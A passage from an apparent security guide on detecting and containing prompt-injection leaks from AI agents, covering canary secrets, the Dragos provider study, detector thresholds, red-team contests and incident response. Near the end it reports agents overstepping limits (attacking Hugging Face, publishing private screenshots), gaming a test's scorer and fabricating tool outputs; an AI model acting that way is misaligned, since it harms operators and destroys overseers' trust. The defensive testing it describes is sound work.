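For the manufacturer's mail assistant, a decoy cloud key is a good first choice. The assistant has no tool that could use one, so its normal work shouldn't set off the alarm. The key would also be a likely target for an attack like EchoLeak, which instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive item in its context. It is less useful against a competitor who wants only prices. For that case, the company could add a fictitious supplier with its own email address to the order sheet, although the competitor might never write to that address.

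Each place needs its own decoy. If the manufacturer puts different keys in the inbox, the purchasing folder and the assistant's standing instructions, the key that someone uses shows where to start looking. It has to keep a list of which decoy is where, and store the list out of the agent's reach. It should also search for copies of the decoys occasionally, because if an employee copies a document containing one to another folder, a leak from that folder will be traced to the original location.

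The alarm should go directly to whoever handles security and include the decoy's location and the time it was used. Sending it to the manager's inbox would be a bad idea, because a hijacked assistant could read the warning and leave it out of its summary of the inbox.

Alarms from innocent use of a decoy are harder to prevent, because a label telling staff not to use the key would also warn a thief. The company can instead tell staff to report any stray password or key they find without trying it. Coding agents need more care, since some look for other credentials when they can't finish a task. If an agent tries a decoy, the alarm shows the company that the agent uses keys nobody gave it, even though nothing was stolen.

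### The Dragos study

In 2026, the security company Dragos tested this method by putting canaries in two million AI prompts. HD Moore, its chief research officer, reported on 19 November that the team had found three breached providers (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

The study was about what happens to a prompt after it leaves the customer. Many companies send their prompts to a router, such as OpenRouter, which forwards each one to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers. A prompt may pass through several companies, and each can read all of it. If the manufacturer had built its mail assistant on such a service, those companies could all have read the purchasing manager's emails and the order sheet.

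From July to November, Dragos sent prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own decoy secrets, including web links, server names, passwords, and keys for Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys were real but belonged to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

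The researchers also mapped the routes their prompts took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address. Some requests contained deliberate errors, and the resulting error messages exposed the chain of companies involved. Dragos traced about two thousand routes and found a system it couldn't identify on several hundred of them.

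### Three compromised providers

Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers stole every request from those periods.

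Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. No provider has confirmed this, but it fits the evidence well, because attackers copying requests at a later stage would probably not have seen the rejected ones.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create their own user accounts to keep their access. Dragos suspects that one attacker was inside two providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both at almost the same time.

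In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" (ZDR) setting, which means the provider shouldn't routinely store the prompt or answer after processing the request. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." An attacker who copies requests as they arrive doesn't need the provider to store them.

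These thefts didn't involve prompt injection, and the prompts went to the services the customer had chosen. Screening the mail assistant's emails or checking its tool calls would have found nothing wrong.

### Resellers and ignored privacy settings

Some people could read prompts without breaking in anywhere, because they were sellers on a marketplace for AI capacity that sends each request to whoever offers the lowest price. Dragos found sellers who offered models at low prices, switched on logging and read what came through. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to the researchers' servers. Customers could end up on this marketplace unknowingly, because one router was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling them. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing this.

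VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports on an earlier study in which 17 of the 400 free routers tested touched the researchers' AWS canary keys.

Dragos also described a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests Dragos had marked as ZDR or "no data collection". This also affected customers who reached the lab's models through American providers. Dragos's report didn't name the lab, but Reuters later reported that it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

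*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an explanation that MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and opened some of them automatically. It said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

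Automatic scanning plausibly explains most of the opened links, but some of Dragos's evidence is harder to explain this way. One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies believes this was a copy of the full prompt, but a log of links like the one MiniMax describes would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been staff investigating Dragos's complaint. After the link scanning stopped on 22 October, someone also tried to download private code collections named in MiniMax prompts. The News International says MiniMax didn't comment on either finding.

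Large American providers also opened links after receiving them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Dragos* that one did so more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for a particular model, lost their ZDR status, some only as a precaution. They must pass a review to regain it. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

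By 1 December, OpenRouter still hadn't named the three providers. Dragos hasn't named the three it found to be breached, and neither company has said whether they are the same three.

Three providers have published their own accounts, which Cornelißen summarises:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had published an access token in a public code repository. Someone used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts and searched them for credentials. Most of the affected requests dated from four days in June and July. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.
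- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that was running without its full protections, and could read requests as the server processed them. This affected requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing error had sent more requests than intended to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them. It gave no dates.

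The incidents at Together and Phala overlap in time with Dragos's earliest and largest breaches, but nobody has confirmed a connection. These statements still make the study more convincing, because Dragos is a security vendor, while the companies that have now admitted to several such problems had an interest in denying them. Atlas Cloud, an American reseller of MiniMax's models, stopped sending them traffic and told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of the models as exposed.

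Dragos recommends that customers choose the providers behind a router individually, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model means fewer companies can read a prompt, though that company can still have a breach.

### What an alarm proves

When someone uses a key that Dragos sent in only one prompt, that prompt has leaked. An opened link is weaker evidence, because software may have opened it without anyone reading the rest of the prompt. Neither event necessarily shows which company on the route leaked the data, so Dragos had to compare many prompts sent by different routes to find out.

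The study also can't show how many prompts people read without using anything in them. A thief interested in business plans could have copied thousands of prompts without using a single key. The study doesn't give a theft rate for ordinary customers either. The attackers took every request during the periods when they were copying, so two hundred stolen keys among two million prompts doesn't mean that one in ten thousand requests was stolen. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled those alongside the test prompts. That is a reasonable inference, but the canaries can't confirm it.

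Planting more decoys improves the chance of an alarm. If a thief steals n decoys and tries each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A thief who tries one stolen key in fifty has a 2% chance of setting off a single decoy and an 87% chance of setting off at least one of a hundred, if the decision to try each key is independent. In practice these decisions aren't independent. A program that tries every key will set off the first decoy it steals. A thief who never tries the keys won't set off any decoys, so a year without an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

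### Ten seconds from theft to use

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which honeypots (computers set up to attract attackers) offered files containing fake AWS credentials. A service from the security company Tracebit sent an alert whenever someone used one of the credentials.

On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of credentials. Within ten seconds it was trying them on Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models, and requesting one of the cheapest models. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels also began trying stolen credentials within ten seconds. In all, six machines took credentials over six days. The report on the thefts gives the total as 53 sets in its summary and 52 in its main text. The thieves disguised their requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers. They also looked for the files where Claude,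 Cursor and other AI tools store their keys, so attackers can target a company's agents for their credentials alone.

The Brussels theft is the best argument for canaries in this report, because only the canary alert revealed it. The honeypots' own logs had no record of that machine, and their last entry was twenty minutes before the theft.

The fake credentials came with a rule that denied almost every action, so the thieves gained nothing and AWS still recorded what they tried. A real key stored beside a decoy would not have that protection, and a thief could be using it before anyone read the alert. Other alarms arrive much later, like the one for the link that a provider opened after two months. The manufacturer should therefore keep its list of decoys and their alarms for much longer than its detailed logs.

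## Testing detectors and setting alarm thresholds

Few innocent events set off a canary, so someone can investigate every alarm. Screens and action checks examine everything an agent reads or does. Nearly all of it is harmless, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than anyone has time to review.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, and 10 of them carry an attack. These numbers are invented, since a company rarely knows how many attacks it receives. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 attacks, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless documents. Its precision is:

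9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

An analyst would have to open about 1,100 alarms for each real attack. For any detector, if b is the share of documents that carry an attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When attacks are this rare, lowering the false positive rate f improves precision far more than raising the detection rate d. Detecting every attack would raise precision only to 0.1%. Cutting f to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms and raises precision to about 8%.

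Tests can hide this problem because they usually contain many attacks. On a test set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless documents, the original detector would raise 450 true alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 99%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure for a detector whose alarms are almost all false in use. The F1 score also depends on the mix of documents, because precision is part of it.

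A company can improve precision by screening only the riskiest documents. If all ten attacks came by outside email, and outside email made up a tenth of the documents, the original detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. But the detector would miss anything that arrived another way, like Alibaba Cloud's text in the output of an official tool.

### Adding a follow-up check

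Suppose a slower check, such as a judge model, re-examines everything that the detector with the 0.01% false positive rate has flagged. The judge keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. On average, that leaves 8.1 true alarms and 1 false one:

8.1 / (8.1 + 1) ≈ 89%

The analyst now has a short list of mostly real attacks, but the company catches only 81% of attacks (0.9 × 0.9) because the judge wrongly dismisses some that the detector caught.

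This calculation assumes that the judge makes few mistakes on the documents it receives, but the detector has already misclassified the harmless ones among them. Both may misclassify a security newsletter that quotes a planted instruction, for the same reason. If the judge kept half of the false alarms instead of 1%, precision would be 14%. If it kept all of them, precision would be 7.5%, slightly worse than without the judge. The company should therefore measure the judge's error rate on harmless documents that the detector has flagged, since its error rate on ordinary mail will be much lower.

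Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of raising an alarm when either of two detectors fires. Two detectors that each catch 90% of attacks would together catch 99% if they missed attacks independently. If both miss the same attacks, the company still catches only 90% and may have twice as many false alarms. Combining a screen with a check on the agent's actions is more promising than combining two screens, because the screen and the action check examine different evidence. If an attack's unusual wording gets it past the screen, the action check could still flag the agent's attempt to email a stranger.

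### Choosing a threshold

To set an alarm threshold, a company can start with the number of alarms its staff can review. Suppose the manufacturer's agents read 10,000 documents a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to check. A false positive rate of 1% would create 100 false alarms a day, almost 17 hours of work. If staff have time to check only ten false alarms a day, the manufacturer can tolerate a rate of 0.1%.

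It then runs the detector over several weeks of its own traffic and sets the threshold so that the detector flags one document in a thousand. A few real attacks may be hidden in that traffic, so someone should read the highest-scoring documents first. Next, the manufacturer adds test attacks to the traffic. The share that scores above the threshold is the detection rate it can expect for attacks of this kind. The large drop that Kale and Vishwanath found in unfamiliar applications showed that a supplier's default threshold cannot replace this step.

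Low error rates take a lot of data to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless documents, we can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless documents, or three days of the manufacturer's traffic. Small sets of test attacks are similarly limited, since a detector that catches all 20 attacks in a test could still miss up to about 14% of similar attacks, and more of other kinds. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

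A detector can have more than one threshold. A moderate score might only make the harness switch off outside links for the rest of the task, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Dropping a supplier's email or calling an analyst should require a higher score. The company should repeat the test attacks after each update to the detector or the agent, and whenever the kind of mail it receives changes. Reviewing alarms shows how many are false, but not how many attacks went undetected.

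### Fixed test suites

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark used in several of the studies in earlier sections, contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated applications. It combines each task with several attacker goals in the same application, which gave 629 attack cases in the first version and 949 in a later one. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. In the original tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases.

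A fixed suite is cheap to run and lets a company compare two detectors on identical attacks. Its results soon become less reliable, though, because developers can train on the suite or tune their products to it. Anthropic warns in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar patterns but fail against new ones. AgentDojo also has far too few harmless tasks to measure a false positive rate of 0.01%.

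### Public contests

Microsoft and academic partners ran a contest called LLMail-Inject from December 2024 to February 2025, using a simulated mail assistant much like the manufacturer's. Contestants tried to write emails that would make the assistant send an unauthorised message despite several of the defences described earlier, including Prompt Shields, spotlighting, TaskTracker and a judge model. The main result was a public collection of 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants. Developers can now train detectors on that collection, so a high score on it means little unless the developer left it out of the training data.

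Gray Swan's contests are more recent and cover more kinds of agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The contest's 41 scenarios involved agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If contestants had divided their attempts evenly among the models, even the lowest rate would have meant about 100 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

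Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to know which model a company uses. The researchers gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to government AI institutes in the UK and the US.

Gray Swan held further rounds until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest, with large prizes, that targets agents in the harnesses customers use. This matters to buyers because a product's harness may add safeguards or weaknesses that the model alone lacks. Reflection, which is one of the sponsors, calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind.

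The contests also supply attacks for a fixed benchmark. For the first half of 2026, Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,804 attacks, in 37 scenarios, that had worked well across several models. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the contests tend to score worse on the benchmark because contestants tailored attacks to them, so it reports scores only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker who tailored attacks to one of the reported models would probably succeed more often than its score suggests.

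### Adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and many failed.

The strength of the attacker makes a large difference. Anthropic uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from earlier attempts. In the coding test described earlier, where probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 to 2.05%, Gray Swan used an older version of Shade. It has since trained a stronger one, for longer and on more varied attacks, and run it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking:

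| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more resistant than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but less resistant against the stronger one, so the older results alone would have misled a buyer choosing between them. The probes stopped most of the attacks that worked on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but relatively few of those that worked on Sonnet 5.

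Anthropic considers this test much harder than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent. This objection is fair for an agent the manufacturer built itself, but weaker for a copilot that thousands of companies use with similar settings, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on it.

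The figures for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a cybersecurity safety classifier passed about 64% of the requests to it. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. But the classifier chose which requests to pass on, so the ones Fable 5.1 kept may have been easier to resist. The combined figure is the relevant one for customers, because the product would switch models in the same way.

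The choice of test attacks matters too, even without an adaptive attacker. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that tests containing only overtly worded attacks understate the risk.

The manufacturer could copy Rahman and Kim's test setup. The agent holds a fake secret, and its tools record each request without carrying it out, so nothing can leak. The tester runs every task twice, once with a clean page and once with a page containing an attack. An attack counts as successful only if the agent keeps the secret in the clean run and leaks it in the attack run. Without the clean run, the tester might blame an attack for a leak that the agent would have caused anyway.

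One test isn't enough, because results can vary even when nothing has changed. Rahman and Kim ran the same set-up twice and counted 64 successful attacks in 160 trials in one run and 51 in the other. A company that installed a new defence between two such runs might wrongly credit or blame the defence for the difference. It should also avoid changing two things at once. If the manufacturer switches to a new model and rewrites its standing instructions on the same day, a test can't show which change affected the result. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method that isolates individual variables, based on a study of 14 models.

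### How well recent models resist

A published success rate may be the share of single attempts that worked, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts worked. The two can differ widely. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly. VentureBeat cites the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, whereas independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. With safeguards on, the chance was still 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

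The table below brings together more recent results:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 attempts |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark | – | 9.2% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% | – |
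| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer, Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios after 200 attempts each |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger Shade, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios after 200 attempts each |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browsing with auto mode on | 0% | 0 of 110 scenarios after 10 attempts each |

Only the three Gray Swan benchmark results are directly comparable. On that benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, and most of the others had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic, whose models did best, published the comparison. The Claude models ran without their special protections against prompt injection, while Anthropic believes other companies' models may have had some of theirs. If so, the comparison understates Anthropic's lead.

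OpenAI's figures come from an August update to its GPT-5.6 system card, as described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The other two versions of the model, Terra and Luna, had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Direct attacks on Sol, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a buyer worried about leaks, because the stranger who emails the manufacturer isn't the assistant's user. TechRepublic notes that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

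The browsing result for Fable 5.1 is encouraging, but it comes from an easier kind of test. Anthropic developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models, so the attacker didn't adapt to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. In an earlier browser test with different attacks, the success rate without safeguards was 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, a much larger drop than the one between the two models.

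The success rate of attacks also depends on the type of agent. After 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 had succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tools. The manufacturer's mail assistant is a tool-using agent. Letting it control a browser window to use an old ordering website might therefore add more risk than changing the model would remove.

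All three companies have released newer models since these tests, so the rates may already be out of date. But test conditions affect the rates more than a few months of progress does. For Fable 5.1 alone, the success rate per attempt without probes ranges from 0.07% to 56.87%, depending on the conditions.

### Questions to ask about a claimed detection rate

- What counted as an attack? The vendor should say whether the rate covers every planted instruction or only those that would have fooled the agent. It should also separate indirect attacks from direct ones.
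- What was the false positive rate at the same threshold? A vendor can catch every attack by flagging everything. Multiplying the false positive rate by the number of documents the company handles each day gives the number of false alarms to expect.
- Whose harmless documents did the vendor use? Short, simple texts produce fewer false alarms than contracts, security newsletters and emails full of requests. The best answer is an offer to run the detector on the customer's own traffic before any purchase.
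- Could the detector have seen the test attacks during training? Public collections such as AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject are easy to train on. PIGuard's results showed how badly a high score on familiar material can mislead.
- Did the attacker know the defence and adapt to it? If so, the vendor should give the number of attempts and say whether the attacker was a person or a program. If the attacks were fixed, the rate is best treated as an upper limit.
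- Does the figure count attempts or scenarios? A rate of 1% per attempt and a rate of 1% after 100 attempts describe very different products. VentureBeat also notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, for which higher is better, while Anthropic gives attack success rates, for which lower is better.
- Exactly what did the vendor test? The answer should name the model, its settings, the safeguards and the type of agent. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs it had labelled "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, so even careful testers get this wrong. If the product sometimes switches to another model, the test should have included those switches.
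- How many attacks and harmless documents did the test include? Tiny differences may be chance. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when the probes were on, and it's unlikely that the probes helped the attacker.
- What did the defence do to ordinary work? False alarms add up over a task, so the vendor should report the share of harmless tasks that the agent still completed.
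- Who ran the test, and when? An outside tester is preferable, even if the vendor paid, provided that the tester chose the attacks. A result from before the last major update describes an older product.
- Can the customer repeat it? A company that may place its own fake secrets and harmless test messages in the product can check the claim for its own agents, and check it again after every update. If the contract forbids such tests, the company has only the vendor's word.

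## Investigating an alarm and containing the leak

When an alarm goes off, a company usually has to act before it knows what happened. Suppose the manufacturer's mail server shows that the mail assistant sent the order sheet to an unfamiliar address at 9:12, when the purchasing manager had asked only for a summary. An analyst opens the alarm at 9:40. The email can no longer be recalled, but the assistant is still running and may send more.

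### Stopping the leak without losing evidence

The analyst should first stop data from leaving, either by stopping the assistant or by blocking the routes it can use to send data out, such as sending mail and fetching links. Blocking the routes is often better because the assistant keeps its context, which the analyst can then copy, while a sudden shutdown can lose anything the harness hasn't saved. But blocking works only if the company knows every route, so if its access table is out of date, it should stop the assistant instead. It should also suspend scheduled tasks and connected agents, which may hold the same data.

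If the assistant runs in a provider's cloud, the company may not control the routes by which data can leave. It can withdraw the assistant's access to mailboxes and files, which prevents further reading. Text already in the assistant's context could still leak, so the company should also end the session.

Next, the analyst copies the logs and the agent's memory and settings files, starting with whatever the system will delete soonest. The memory may contain the planted instruction, so nobody should clear it before the analyst has a copy. This applies even if the organization has a sensible routine of clearing memory, as RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* advises when it recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that nobody needs any more.

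An analyst who asks an ordinary AI assistant to summarise the copy may pass the attacker's instructions to a second agent. Staff who want help from AI should use a model without tools and display its answers as plain text.

### Tracing the email to its source

The investigator starts from the email and reads backwards to the first step that the manager's request doesn't explain. Here that step is the assistant's search for the order sheet at 9:10, so whatever caused the leak was probably in the context by then. The recipient's address is a good search term, because an attacker has to tell the agent where to send the data. If the address appears in only one incoming message, that message is the likely source. The source can be much older than the task, for example a memory entry from March.

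An investigator can test a suspicious message by rerunning the step with and without it, using fake data and tools that record calls without carrying them out. One harmless result is weak evidence that the message is safe, because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow, as Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI incidents. If planted text works in one run out of five, ten independent reruns will all look harmless about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

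The investigator must also determine what the agent read and what data left the company. The task leaked at least the data found in outgoing requests, and at most everything in the agent's context during the task. Here, the order sheet certainly leaked, and the fourteen emails may have. If the record of outgoing requests is incomplete, the company should assume that the whole context leaked. It should then look for other traffic to the same destination, from any agent, as far back as its records go.

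### Replacing passwords and keys

The company should treat any password or key in the context as exposed, even if nobody can show that it left. It should cancel the password or key, issue a new one and end any sessions opened with the old one, then check whether anyone has used it since the leak began. The thieves who took the decoy AWS keys tried them within ten seconds. Yet companies take a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public code repository, according to a Verizon figure cited by the software company Sonar.

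Coding agents leave copies of secrets in places that people may not think to check. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports on a study of public repositories by the security company Apiiro. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in the local settings file that Claude Code uses for this feature, and another 1,160 in shared settings, saved chat transcripts and the repositories' history. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file leaves it in the history, so the company that leaked the secret has to replace it.

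### Why ending the session is not enough

Ending a session clears the context, but the stranger's email is still in the inbox, so the assistant could read it again later and send another file. The instruction may also have spread. An agent can save it to memory, quote it in a document that other agents read, or write it into a settings file, as the Kiro flaws showed.

Criminals have started to exploit this persistence. Sonar describes Mini Shai-Hulud as the first real-world supply chain attack designed to persist through coding agents' sessions. A supply chain attack hides malicious code in software that other developers install. Mini Shai-Hulud checks more than 80 environment variables, settings that often contain passwords, and more than 130 file locations.

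The company therefore has to search every inbox, shared document, agent memory, skill and settings file for the same text. It should use an ordinary search program, since an agent might follow any instructions it finds. An exact match will miss reworded copies, so the search should also cover the sender, the destination address and any unusual phrases. The company should move the copies somewhere no agent can read them rather than delete them, because investigators may need them.

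Memory is harder to clean because an agent may have based later entries on the planted one. If the record links each change to the item that caused it, the company can remove those entries too. Otherwise, it is safer to restore the memory to its state before the planted text arrived. The company can then turn the outward routes back on one at a time, testing each with fake data.

### Attack, mistake or misuse

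These steps are much the same whatever caused the leak. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that CISA, NIST and CERT define an insider threat by access rather than intent, so the definition can cover an AI agent without harmful intent. But the company still needs to know the cause so it can prevent a repeat and avoid blaming the wrong person.

| Entry in the record | Points to an attack | Points to an agent's mistake | Points to misuse by a person |
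|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Doesn't call for the action | Calls for a result that the agent reached badly | Asks for the data or the transfer |
| Text read just before | Contains a matching instruction or false detail | Contains an error, such as a missing file | Contains nothing that explains the action |
| Destination | Appears only in an outsider's text | Fits the task but is too public, or is the wrong recipient | Comes from the user |

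No single row is reliable. In September 2026 the security company Glow described a leak that could easily have looked like employee theft. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) says that Glow attributes 93% of the cases to repositories under an employee's personal username.

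The developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to proposed changes. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach a picture, so the agents created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. When Glow reproduced this in a lab, the agent's recorded reasoning contained exactly that explanation. In Mitiga's demonstration, a coding agent also copied private material to a public repository, but it was following instructions in a planted skill. The two uploads would look alike in a log of tool calls, so an investigator needs the text each agent had read to tell them apart.

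The account name may not show who acted either. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built in customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. An entry under the purchasing manager's name could therefore record an action by the manager or by an agent. If an employee wrote the planted text, the leak is both an attack and misuse.

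### The coding agent that exposed passwords

In the case TechRadar reported on 22 November 2026, the coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file seems to have made a mistake. It failed to find the file just before it acted oddly, and its wide search for settings was a bad way to continue an ordinary code review. According to Udinmwen, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Ending a session would not have solved this, since the agent did the same thing in the next one. Restricting which files and variables it could read would have been a better remedy than another warning.

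The agent's "confession" in TechRadar's headline is weak evidence of what caused the leak. A model asked to explain a leak writes a plausible account from the text in its context, and a hijacked agent could leave out the planted instruction. The file reads and error messages in the log deserve more weight.

The original research is hard to trace. TechRadar's tags for the story name NordLayer and its product AI Scout, which suggests but doesn't establish that NordLayer supplied the account. NordLayer sells tools for controlling how staff use AI. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered AI Scout, which shows a company's AI tools, prompts and agents in one view. The case illustrates how an agent can expose passwords by mistake, but not how often this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage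 without an attacker, though Cyera also sells security products.

### Agents that act against their operators' wishes

An agent can also break rules deliberately without a planted instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In August, they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

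According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the incident began when one agent decided it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining, based on their recorded reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

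An investigator who finds no planted text can't conclude that the agent is safe or that its user is responsible. If the agent deliberately broke a restriction, the record may show that it knew about the restriction and looked for a way around it. Messages between agents matter too, because the text that misled one agent may have come from another agent in the same company.

Some agents also deliberately produced false tool outputs, which appeared in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The false outputs the researchers saw were all tests that were easy to notice, and they found no case of an agent editing the source of the transcripts. Still, this is another reason to check an agent's own log against the mail server's.

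This behaviour is much less likely in a mail assistant. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main cause was an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%.

Sometimes an investigator can't determine the cause of a leak, for example when the log lacks the text the model received. A vague request makes the cause even harder to identify. If the manager had asked the assistant to "answer anything routine", sending the order sheet to a stranger could be a clumsy reply or the result of a planted instruction. In such cases the company should contain the leak as if it were an attack, because an unnecessary search does little harm compared with a second theft. It should also record the cause as unknown and not discipline anyone based only on an account name.

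### How published guidance compares

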